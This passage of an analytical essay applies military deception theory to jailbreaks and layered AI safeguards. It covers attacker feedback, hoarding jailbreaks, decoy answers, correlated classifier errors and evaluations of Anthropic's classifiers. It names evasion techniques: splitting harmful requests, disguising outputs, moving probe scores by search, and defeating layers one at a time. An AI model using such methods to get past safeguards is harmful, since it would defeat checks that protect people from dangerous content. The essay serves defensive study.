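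Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access for an attacker. At the highest, the attacker can inspect the model's internal workings, which is far more than a customer sees. At the middle level, the attacker sees the scores the model gives to possible outputs, and at the lowest, only the finished text. An evaluator could run the same attacker with the same budget at each level to measure how many attempts each extra kind of information saves.

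Researchers had already learned this lesson before 2025 from image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks soon broke many published defences. Nasr and colleagues see one difference, that programs needing little computation beat people at fooling image classifiers, while human experts still did better than programs against language models. The experts' advantage may already be shrinking, since the UK AI Security Institute announced its automated attack on the best-defended systems four months later.

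### Denying the attacker feedback

An obvious defence is to stop the deceiver from seeing the result. A safeguard cannot do this completely, because users have to receive some reply, but a developer can make the feedback slower, harder to get or less informative. The discussion of each option below is inference, and the numbers are illustrative.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. At 100 requests a day, an attacker needs ten days for 1,000 tries. That delay is a small obstacle for a patient attacker, unless the developer changes the safeguard in the meantime.

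Banning accounts hinders this testing more. If a developer closes an account after 20 refusals on dangerous subjects, an attacker whose method works once in 1,000 tries has about a 2% chance of success per account and needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 tries. A ban is of little use if an email address is enough to open a new account, but quite useful if the developer checks identity documents. Bans could also shut out legitimate users, since a virologist or a security tester might get 20 refusals in a week of ordinary work.

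Uninformative refusals can limit what an attacker learns from testing. If a refusal by the model looks different from a block by a classifier, or takes a different time to arrive, the attacker learns which layer to work on. Identical messages after identical delays would hide which layer responded. The attacker would still learn that the attempt had failed, and honest users would no longer learn what to change in their requests. Developers would also be unwise to rely on this secrecy alone. Nasr and colleagues follow an old convention in security research and assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

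A developer can also wait a random number of days or weeks after an offence before closing the account, so that the attacker can't be sure which request was the cause. Pappa and Williams, in *The Agentic AI Army That Never Was*, retell a Cold War case from Whaley that shows how much a target can gain by hiding its reactions. In the 1970s the Soviets moved or hid missile equipment to keep it from an American spy satellite, the KH-11. The CIA then changed the satellite so that it sent its pictures through another satellite instead of straight to the ground. The Soviets could no longer detect transmissions, concluded that the satellite was dead and stopped hiding the missiles. They later learned from a spy that it was still working.

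The CIA could keep quiet because it only wanted to watch, but a developer who delays a ban lets the attacker keep working. Delay therefore works better for closing accounts than for blocking answers, and better against slow frauds than against requests where a single answer could do great harm.

None of these measures affects an attacker who practises elsewhere, for instance on a model whose weights anyone can download. If what works there also works on the commercial model, the attacker arrives with most of the testing already done. But every attempt on the commercial model itself passes through the developer's own computers, so the developer can learn that someone is searching, even if the attacker can use a thousand refusals to learn what fails. The British did not have this problem with Ultra, because they could read German messages without leaving any trace in Germany.

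### Decoy answers

A target can also lie to the deceiver. Daniel and colleagues point out that deceivers have the same trouble judging feedback as targets have judging signals, since either may be false. Deceivers therefore value covert sources such as codebreaking and espionage most highly. In the Netherlands, German intelligence controlled all the Allied agents for several years and used their radios to send the British false reports. The British were deceived even though they were playing the same trick on the Germans in England.

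A jailbreaker's feedback comes openly from the target, so by this reasoning it is easy to corrupt. A developer could answer some blocked requests with a decoy, meaning a plausible answer with errors that make it useless. Suppose 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed and the system sends decoys for 10% of the attempts it blocks. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 would get real answers and 99 would get decoys, so only about 9% of the apparent successes would be real.

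How well a decoy answer works depends on whether the attacker can check it. An Allied deception planner wrote in September 1944 that an enemy reacts only to information that at least one other source confirms. Someone who asks for software to break into a computer can test it within minutes, while someone who asks about a pathogen may need a laboratory and weeks of work. Decoys should therefore work better in biology than in cybersecurity, but honest biologists would also find them harder to spot.

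Honest users would also receive most of the decoys. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in 1,000 requests on a sensitive subject is harmful, and that a classifier flags 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 99 harmful and 999 harmless ones. If the system answered every flagged request with a decoy, honest users would get about ten false answers for every one that an attacker got.

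Someone who gets a decoy answer instead of a refusal may act on it rather than look elsewhere, and in medicine or chemistry could come to harm. Once people knew about the practice, they would also have reason to doubt every answer on a sensitive subject. The political scientist Axelrod (1979) argues in a footnote to *The Rational Timing of Surprise* that deception is hardly immoral in a relationship based on violence, but that it makes a relationship less trusting and more hostile when the conflict is less than total. An AI developer is not at war with its customers, so this seems a strong reason against decoy answers in a public chatbot.

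Decoys do less damage in places where honest people have no reason to go. Pappa and Williams, who design deceptions for company networks, imagine a fictitious junior engineer who blogs about an invented project and the AI agent that helps with it. An intruder who searches the network for the project finds a link to a fake login page, then another page with a warning about confidential access. Signing in there alerts the security staff at once. These steps discourage curious employees from continuing, which reduces false alarms.

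Some of Pappa and Williams's decoys are obvious on purpose. An intruder who notices a file with a suspiciously tempting name may avoid it, feel confident that they have seen through the deception, and carry on towards a better-hidden decoy. Their only evidence that such decoys improve detection is anecdotal, from their own operations.

Prompt injection might allow something similar, because the attacker and the user are different people. A system that detects a planted instruction to send private files to a stranger could send fake files and tell the user what it had done. That would mislead only the attacker. In a jailbreak, the suspected attacker is the user, so the developer would be lying to a customer.

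Giving a weaker answer raises a milder version of the problem. If a system passes doubtful queries to a less capable model, as Fable 5 did, announcing the switch gives an attacker feedback, while concealing it leaves honest users thinking that the weaker answer is the best available.

### When to spend a surprise

An attacker who has found something that works has to decide when to use it. The British faced this choice with Ultra, since acting on a decoded message could reveal that they were reading German codes. In the 1970s, writers disagreed about whether the British had left Coventry to a German air raid to keep the secret. Axelrod, who records that dispute, treats double agents, broken codes, spies and new weapons as cases of the same problem. Using any of them can produce a surprise but usually risks exposing the source or weapon, so its owner has to judge whether the current opportunity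 is worth that risk.

The model imagines a series of events, each with a stake that measures how much it matters. The owner knows the present stake but only the probabilities of future ones. For this type of model, Axelrod proved that the best policy is a threshold, t. The owner uses the asset whenever the stake is at least t and otherwise holds it back. The value of the asset depends on three other quantities:

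- E is the gain from using the asset, as a multiple of the stake. Holding it back costs the owner the stake itself.
- Q is the chance that the asset survives being used.
- D is the discount rate, the fraction by which a gain is worth less if it comes one event later.

Let p be the chance that the stake reaches t, H the mean of the stakes at or above t, and L the mean of those below it. The value V of the asset then satisfies

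V = E·p·H − (1 − p)·L + (1 − D)·[1 − (1 − Q)·p]·V

The first two terms give the expected result of the present event. The last term is the value of still having the asset at the next one. The owner loses it only by using it, which has probability p, and then having it fail to survive, which has probability 1 − Q. Solving for V gives

V(t) = [E·p·H − (1 − p)·L] / [D + (1 − D)·(1 − Q)·p]

H and L should be means of the stakes, although the CIA's *Deception Maxims* prints them as plain integrals. Plain integrals would already include the probabilities, so the formula would count them twice. With E = 2, Q = 0 and D = 0, the formula reproduces all six values Axelrod lists for the dice game in his paper, but only if H and L are means. The best policy in the game is to wait for a three or higher, which is worth $8.25, whereas plain integrals would give $5.75.

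Suppose the stake is 1 in 90% of events and 20 in the other 10%, with E = 3, D = 0.05 and Q = 0.2. If the owner waits for a stake of 20, p = 0.1, H = 20 and L = 1, so the asset is worth (6 − 0.9)/(0.05 + 0.076), or about 40. If the owner uses it every time, p = 1 and H is the overall mean of 2.9, so the asset is worth 8.7/0.81, or about 11. The table repeats the calculation for other values of Q.

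| Chance that the asset survives a use (Q) | Value if used every time | Value if saved for a stake of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 86 |
| 1 | 174 | 102 |

In this example, the owner does better to save the asset for the rare big event unless Q, the chance that the asset survives each use, is at least about 0.955. Even a one-in-twenty risk of losing the asset at each use is enough to justify saving it.

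Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to stockpiled ways of breaking into computers, such as zero-day exploits, which use software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. They distinguish two chances of survival. Stealth (S) is the chance that a method will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now, and Persistence (P) is the chance if the owner does not. They also drop the cost of holding back. If w is what a dollar next period is worth today and G(t) is the average gain from a use, their formula is

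V(t) = p·G(t) / [1 − w·P + p·w·(P − S)]

When P = 1, this expression has the same denominator as the 1979 formula, with S in place of Q and w in place of 1 − D. Low Stealth, high Persistence, and stakes that are usually small but occasionally huge all favour waiting. If the stakes never vary, the best policy is to use the method immediately and for as long as it works. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who profit from stolen credit card data.

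They also apply the model to real attacks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, depended on four zero-day exploits, so it probably had low Persistence. Its designers hid it well enough that it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high too, so the model predicts early use, and Stuxnet apparently was used early.

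Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco fits the model less well. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Low Stealth is a reason to wait, yet Iran seems to have attacked in haste. Axelrod and Iliev's explanation is that Iran presumably saw high stakes in showing that it was not passive. The explanation is plausible, but an analyst who estimates the stakes after seeing what the attacker did can make the model fit almost any timing.

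### Who would save a jailbreak?

Applied to AI safeguards, the model predicts that attackers will save their best methods when developers patch quickly, because Q is low if a developer repairs a weakness soon after someone exploits it. This is an inference, since neither of Axelrod's papers concerns jailbreaks. Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 within three weeks, so anyone who had been saving that technique for something important lost it.

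However, developers also retrain models, replace them and repair weaknesses that their own testers find, which can stop a method from working before anyone has used it. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, these changes lower Persistence, which gives attackers a reason to use a method quickly. In the worked example, with S = 0.2 and no penalty for holding back, saving a method is worth about 48 and using it every time about 11 if an unused method always survives. Saving remains better until Persistence falls to about 0.49. So an attacker who expects half of all unused jailbreaks to stop working before the next opportunity has almost no reason to save one.

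Flaws in ordinary software can last much longer than that. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox. Jailbreaks probably don't last as long, because a new version of a model can appear within months, as Fable 5.1 did after Fable 5. But if most jailbreaks still work on the next version, their Persistence may not be much lower.

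Attackers also have more reason to hold back a jailbreak that would be expensive to replace. By FAR.AI's estimates, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably cost more than 200 times as much to find as one of Grok 4.5, so an attacker would be more careful with it. If this is right, attackers will hoard jailbreaks more as safeguards improve.

The model also predicts that attackers will behave differently depending on how much their stakes vary over time. Someone who writes phishing messages gains about as much on one day as on another, so the model predicts they will use a jailbreak until it fails. A group that wants help with one large attack has much more to gain at one particular time, which favours waiting. Hoarding jailbreaks may therefore be uncommon overall but typical of the attackers developers fear most.

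A method that a defender has blocked may become useful to attackers again. Pappa and Williams describe a case from the Second World War in which the Germans had adjusted their radar equipment to look for newer British devices, so the British distorted its detection with an older one. The Germans noticed and adapted, but about a year later the British brought the old device back and it worked again. Similarly, a developer who trains only against current jailbreaks could be caught by an old one. Keeping old attacks in the test set is a precaution that takes little effort.

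### What bounties and red-team tests can show

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting a weakness, and red-teaming means attacking a system to test it. In Axelrod's terms, both are usually low-stakes events. Someone whose method is worth 40 will not hand it over for 10, and someone who wants the money can report a weaker method and keep the best one. A bounty should therefore attract mainly people who would never misuse a jailbreak and attackers who have methods to spare.

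Contests of this kind can still find many successful attacks. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest produced 265 against one of the two defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, and 178 against the other. Fixing the weaknesses that honest testers find may also disable methods that attackers are saving, provided both groups have found the same weaknesses. If the overlap were as small as the rediscovery rate for browser flaws, a bounty would hardly reduce the number of methods attackers have saved.

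A developer could estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered with a technique that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose that team A finds 40 weaknesses and team B, working independently, finds 30, with six on both lists. Team B has found 15% of team A's weaknesses, so its own 30 are probably about 15% of the total, which makes the total about 200. Together the teams have found 64, so about 136 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are easy for everyone to find, and the teams need a clear rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same weakness.

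A developer could test whether attackers are hoarding by changing their incentives. If it suddenly raises a bounty, strong methods that arrive within a day or two probably came from somebody's stock, while those that arrive a month later may be new. The developer could also announce a retirement date for a model. This sharply lowers the Persistence of any method that works only on that model, so attackers who have been saving such methods should use them before the date, and the developer should see a burst of unfamiliar attacks. If no burst came, attackers might be holding little, or they might expect their methods to work on the next model.

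Hoarding would also make a clean record hard to interpret. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. That may be because nobody had one, or because somebody was waiting to use one. A developer's records may omit the best methods because attackers are saving them, much as Whaley's lists of battles omitted deceptions that failed. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. One possible reason, based on the model, is that most past events were small and a clever opponent would have held back in them.

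A developer can also reduce the reward for waiting. Axelrod makes a similar point about treaties, where withdrawing in stages can keep the stakes roughly equal, so that neither side reaches a moment when a surprise would be especially rewarding. In the worked example with Q = 0.2, cutting the high stake from 20 to 5 reverses the result, making it better to use the asset every time (worth 5.2) than to save it (worth 4.8). For an AI system, this could mean keeping the most dangerous abilities out of the public version, so that even a perfect jailbreak yields less. Attackers would then have more reason to use their methods early and on small things, where the developer can notice and repair the weakness.

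## Are several independent checks better than one strong one?

A developer can also make a working attack harder to find by checking each request in several different ways. The scientist R. V. Jones recommended this approach to anyone who might face deception. The CIA's *Deception Maxims* turned his advice into a rule called Jones's lemma. Under this rule, deception gets harder as the target gains channels of information, although it gets easier, within limits, as the deceiver controls more of those channels.

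Jones illustrated the point with wartime devices. British bombers dropped metal strips that looked like aircraft on German radar screens. A strip reflects best when its length is about half the radar's wavelength, so the strips worked best against a defender who had only radar, at a single frequency. The most successful naval mines exploded only when they detected a ship's magnetism, its noise and the change in water pressure all at once. A minesweeper could imitate one of these signals, but Jones noted that a decoy producing all of them would have to be very like a ship. He concluded that it may be better to build two or three independent detectors than to put the same effort into one. In a later talk, *Some Lessons in Intel*, he recommended both adding channels and making each more sophisticated, so that a false signal is less likely to pass for a real one.

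Jones also observed that telephone hoaxes are easy because the hoaxer has no appearance to fake. By the same reasoning, hoaxing a chatbot with typed messages should be easier still, because the hoaxer has no voice to fake either.

If any layer of a safeguard can block a request, a jailbreaker, like the minesweeper, has to satisfy every check at once. Both systems can also get genuine cases wrong. The mine may not fire under an unusually quiet ship, and one of the safeguard's layers may block an honest user.

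### What correlation does to the numbers

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, they will both miss only 1%. If p is the share each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

With r = 0.5, this comes to 5.5%, more than five times the rate with independent checks. With r = 1, the second check catches no attacks that the first misses.

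The formula also shows when Jones's advice fails. Suppose a developer could spend the same money on a second check that misses 10% or on improving the existing one until it misses 5%. Adding the second check is better only if r is below about 0.44.

Checks can be correlated even if their designs have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose there are two checks, and 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard. Each check misses 5% of the easy attacks and 55% of the hard ones. Each therefore misses 10% overall, and both miss 3.25%, the same as if r were 0.25. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard will send only those, and both checks will miss about 30% of them.

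### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Many AI checks read the same text, learned from similar data and started from the same base model. Buying the second check from another company may not make the two checks independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the group of 71, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time in the group of 349, where random choice would give 13%.

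In both groups, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did models with the same architecture in the larger group, where Kim and colleagues could check this. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. A developer who combines the two most accurate models may therefore choose a pair whose errors overlap more than most.

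*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But two forecasters who always answered 50% would also have perfectly correlated errors, since both would make the same error on every question. Some of this correlation comes from the questions and is little evidence of how the models think. Both studies also tested general knowledge or forecasting, so they are only indirect evidence of how classifiers behave under attack.

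### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented layered safeguard is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and used it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One screened the user's input, and the other screened the model's output as the model produced it. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The system increased the computing required by about 23% and the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

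Red-teamers later found two ways around this arrangement. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, so that it never reached the input classifier in one piece. They could also have the answer written in disguised language, which the output classifier failed to recognise without access to the question. In both cases, each classifier lacked information that the other had.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Red-teamers found weaknesses in it at about half the earlier rate. In this case, one check that saw the whole conversation did better than two that each saw half. Like the mine, the single classifier could compare its signals. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, found that seeing both sides also helps honest users,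 because the same detection model raised markedly fewer false alarms when it read the answer as well as the request.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues built two cheaper versions. In the first, a cascade, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. In the production version, a probe (described below) replaces the small classifier and also contributes to the final score.

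The table compares the four systems, with costs relative to the two-classifier system. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
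|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The production version would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the two-classifier system still added about 23%. The refusal rate is also much lower than the original 0.38%, but most of that drop came before the new designs, when Anthropic's rebuilt two-classifier system cut it to 0.073%.

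There is weaker evidence that the production version is harder to break. If it had serious weaknesses at the same rate as the two-classifier system, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 on average, but would turn up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions partway through.

No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail on the cascade or the production version. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A month after the paper, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack on the best-defended systems. Both are reasons not to treat the bounty results as a limit on what attackers can do.

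The cascade blocks an exchange only if both of its stages flag it, so an attacker needs to fool only one. For that reason, it is not an example of Jones's advice, even though it has two checks. Cunningham and colleagues compensated by making the first stage very sensitive, which was practical because a flag there triggers the second check rather than a refusal. The cascade's weakness rate was almost the same as the single exchange classifier's, which makes sense because the second check saves money without adding protection.

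Satisfying several checks can also make an attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. This resembles Jones's remark about the decoy, because an attack that looks harmless at every stage may lose much of what made it harmful. The difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

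### Reading the model's internal activations

A probe is a very simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, instead of text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

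Every check was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the larger of two separate classifiers, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, even though Anthropic had trained all three on similar data and had used another of its classifiers to label the probe's data. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two classifiers' scores brought only a modest gain. This supports Jones's preference for different kinds of detector and suggests that what a check reads can matter as much as what it was trained on. But the correlation was measured across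 all the scores, not just the misses, so it is not the r in the formula.

A probe can do much worse against an attacker who targets it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, built one that, given a harmful request and a harmless one, scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. It blocked none of the attacks, because the attacker's search had moved their scores into the range the probe gave to harmless requests. That attacker could check every candidate against the probe before sending it, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The probe also read only one layer of a small model, whereas Anthropic's read every layer and did worse when it read fewer. Even so, Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe failed in much the same way as the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested.

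### How far safeguards fail together

That probe was one of seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed placed around Vicuna-7B, an open model they chose because it is easy to attack. The others were a second probe, two filters for odd-looking text, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, a method that takes a vote over slightly altered copies of the request, and a guard model (a separate language model that classifies requests and answers). Alotaibi and Ahmed say that people who recommend stacking safeguards usually assume the safeguards make different mistakes, but that nobody had measured this for any pair.

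The researchers attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests got through. Two safeguards might fail on the same requests only because the model answers some requests more readily than others. To allow for this, they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, and the results of the two runs correlated at 0.62.

Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that level, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the margin of error. Among pairs that did not include the guard model, differences in how readily the model answered each request explained 71% of the association. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but the experiment could not show that similar designs were the reason.

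The 0.62 correlation does not fit the formula above, because the attacker wrote a new prompt for each safeguard. It measures whether harmful requests that got past one safeguard also tended to get past another, while the formula describes two checks judging the same prompt. Neither figure shows what happens when an attacker targets all the safeguards at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the whole stack, and in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than the separate results implied.

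The guard model alone cut attack success from 74% to 3%. The voting method cut it only to 65%, and the other five checks made no measurable difference. But the guard model let through 19% of a second kind of attack, which used only a thirtieth as much search effort. A developer who had kept only the guard model because of the first result would have overestimated its protection, though adding the six weaker checks might not have stopped the attacks it missed.

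### Signals from outside the conversation

All these checks depend on text that the attacker wrote or caused the model to write. Account history is more independent, because it includes when someone opened the account, how they pay and what they asked for last month. Developers do not seem to have published how many attacks such signals stop, how many honest users they affect or what they cost.

The formula suggests that even a poor account check could be worth having. Suppose a text classifier misses 10% of attacks and an account check misses half of all attackers, independently of the text. Together they miss 5%, slightly less than two text classifiers that each miss 10% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. An account check this weak would probably also flag many honest people, so it would be better used to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

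Under the second half of Jones's lemma, an attacker who buys an old account with a clean record can tell a more believable false story, because they control that channel too. An account signal is most useful when it is hard to fake, as with the identity checks some developers require for access to less restricted models.

### "Kherson first"

More channels do not always prevent surprise. In 2022, drones and satellites watched the battlefield in Ukraine, and soldiers and civilians posted what they saw online, yet Ukraine still surprised Russia. That summer, Ukrainian officials talked openly about an offensive in Kherson, in the south, and Russia moved some of its best troops there from Kharkiv, in the north-east. Ukraine attacked at Kherson on 29 August. About a week later it struck the weakened front in Kharkiv, and by 11 September it had retaken more than 1,000 square miles.

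Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, pointed out in Michigan Public's *A war with recurring themes* (2022) that Russia had satellites and excellent electronic warfare equipment, and concluded that its processes for using them must be poor. At least one channel had carried an accurate warning, since *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 8* (Stepanenko, Mappes and colleagues) records that Russian military bloggers had been warning of an attack in the Kharkiv region for days. Some complained that their commanders had failed to prepare for something obvious.

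Many of the other channels repeated one story. Mitchell (2024), in *Assessing Deception Projection via OSINT*, counted 16,930 mentions of a Kherson counter-offensive in English-language news and social media between April and August, and 12,344 of them (73%) were reposts. An analyst who treated each mention as a separate source would have greatly overestimated the evidence. Mitchell suggests Russia's secret collection was weak at the time and its staffs may have relied on open sources instead.

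Russian troop movements increased along with the number of mentions, but Mitchell warns that the data cannot show whether one caused the other. Some of the talk may have reflected preparations for a real offensive. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 11* argues that Ukraine had committed too much force at Kherson for the attack to be only a diversion. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 7*, by Hird, Mappes and colleagues, had called the Kharkiv attack "opportunistic", which suggests that the Ukrainians may partly have exploited an opening they had not planned. The Russians correctly expected an attack at Kherson, and their mistake was to think they could safely weaken Kharkiv.

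*The Kherson Ruse*, by Huw Dylan, David Gioe and Joe Littell for the Modern War Institute, gives two reasons for that mistake. Kherson made sense as a target to Russian commanders because it was farther from Russian supply lines and already had an active resistance. The Russian army also discouraged officers from questioning their superiors, so a junior officer with contrary evidence had little reason to press it.

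American commanders made a similar mistake in Korea in 1950. Regens and Vandepeer describe months of intercepted messages about Chinese units moving towards the border, followed by fighting with Chinese troops. General MacArthur and his intelligence chief had already decided that China would not intervene in force, and they filtered out reports that contradicted this view. Russia was surprised again at Kursk in August 2024, even though its authorities had known such an attack was possible, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian authorities failed to act on warnings before Ukrainian attack, documents show* (2024).

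Jones's lemma is only that extra channels make deception harder, so these cases do not refute it. They are also famous surprises, and nobody has counted the ruses that satellites and drones exposed. But they show a limit on what more sensors can achieve. Suppose each sensor independently misses an attack 10% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that the commander will explain away whatever the sensors report. The chance of surprise is then 28% with one sensor, 20.8% with two and 20.1% with three, and adding more sensors cannot bring it below 20%.

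An AI system can have a similar bottleneck, though this is an inference from the military cases. If a developer trains every classifier from one constitution, they will probably all miss a kind of harm that the constitution overlooks. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also inherit its mistakes, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. To reduce this risk, a developer could have two teams define the forbidden content separately and train one classifier on each definition. The developer should also let at least one check block a request on its own.

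### What each extra layer costs

The main objection to this advice is that every check that can block a request on its own adds false alarms. Seven independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag 6.8% of them. The same independence that stops attackers therefore also blocks more requests from honest users.

The real figure can be far worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each of their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of ordinary instructions. On harmless requests from the study's test sets, the safeguards' separate results implied that the whole stack would refuse 60%, but it refused 83%. Such test sets usually contain requests that look suspicious, so ordinary users would be refused less often, but no company could sell a system like this.

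Extra layers also add little protection if an attacker can tell from a refusal which layer blocked the attempt. Suppose two independent layers each let through one attempt in 100. An attacker who sees only a final refusal needs about 10,000 tries on average to pass both, but one who can solve the layers separately needs about 200. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a series of safeguards this way, one stage at a time.

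Combining the checks into a single score, as Anthropic's production system does for the exchanges it escalates, eases both problems. A mildly suspicious result from one check no longer blocks an honest user, and an attacker cannot see which check flagged the request. The drawback is that a confident but wrong result can outweigh a correct one, much as MacArthur's staff overruled the reports from the border. A developer could let any single check block an exchange on the few subjects where one answer could do great harm, and use a combined score everywhere else.

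A layer that stops few attacks still adds false alarms. An evaluator can find such layers by removing each one in turn, letting the attacker adapt, and measuring both attack success and refusals of harmless requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the first layers to test would be the five safeguards that made no measurable difference on their own.

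## Does making a safeguard more suspicious protect it?

Instead of adding another layer, a developer can make the existing safeguards more suspicious by training the model on more refusals, instructing it to expect tricks, or lowering the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Critics of the CIA wanted something similar in the late 1970s because they thought its analysts had been too trusting about Soviet missiles. Heuer doubted that more alertness would help and thought it could make things worse.

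### Heuer's paradox

Heuer argued in his essay for Daniel and colleagues that being more alert to deception can make an analyst easier to deceive. People revise an estimate only when they notice that new evidence conflicts with it. An analyst who expects deception can easily explain away any conflict by assuming the enemy planted the evidence. The analyst therefore trusts all the evidence less and relies more on existing beliefs. If the enemy's deception confirms those beliefs, the analyst will throw out the true reports because they are the ones that don't fit.

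Suppose a German analyst starts with the illustrative odds of 4 to 1 for Calais over Normandy, then receives a report that would turn up 80% of the time if Normandy were the target and 10% of the time if Calais were. An analyst who takes the report at face value will think Normandy 67% likely. A more suspicious analyst thinks there is an even chance that the Allies are planting such reports, in which case one would turn up 80% of the time whatever the target. The report is then only about 1.8 times as likely under Normandy as under Calais, so Calais remains the favourite at 69%. The suspicious analyst reasons correctly but still reaches the wrong answer, because the initial odds favoured the wrong target.

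Heuer himself said that the paradox applies only when the deceiver wants to reinforce what the target already believes. Ignoring the evidence and keeping the old belief is a good defence against a deceiver who wants to confuse the target or change its mind. But by Whaley's count, 79% of his 68 strategic cases exploited a preconception, so the paradox would apply to most of them.

In his 1981 article, Heuer put the point more mildly. He wrote that alertness to deception might help an analyst who had never considered it, but would often be of no value. He inferred this from general findings about perception, not from an experiment that made people more suspicious and counted how often they were fooled.

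By inference, the paradox suggests that if an AI model learns to distrust what users say about themselves, it will have to rely more on how their requests look. It would then refuse honest people whose requests look alarming, however well they explain themselves, and still help attackers whose requests look ordinary. Suspicion should be more useful against attacks that try to overturn the model's expectations, such as demands that it take on a new identity.

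### True statements mistaken for tricks

Whaley found ten cases in which one side's detailed plans reached the enemy before an attack. Five sets were genuine and five were fake. According to Heuer, the enemy believed all five fakes and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fabrications.

The US Army's *FM 90-2* describes one example of each error. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft carrying officers with the plans for attacking Belgium and Holland made a forced landing in Belgium. The officers tried to burn the plans but failed. The Belgian authorities thought the Germans could not be so careless and concluded that the papers were a plant. In North Africa, the British printed a map that misrepresented which ground was easy to cross, then left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. The Germans believed the map and advanced over rough ground straight to the Alam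 el Halfa ridge, a strong British position.

Daniel and colleagues suggest that the fakes may have succeeded because the deceivers took care to make the loss of such valuable papers plausible. A real accident can look too good to be true because nobody has prepared an explanation for it.

If genuine and fake plans had been equally believable, a result favouring the fakes this strongly would have occurred by chance only about 2% of the time. But the way the cases were selected may explain part of the result. An enemy who believed a genuine leak would usually not have been surprised, and Whaley's strategic inventory excluded battles with neither surprise nor deception. If the ten cases came from that inventory, he may have missed some in which an analyst rightly trusted a genuine document.

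Suspicion can also lead people to mistake a friendly act for a threat. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack. Heuer thought such mistakes might be more common than histories of deception suggest.

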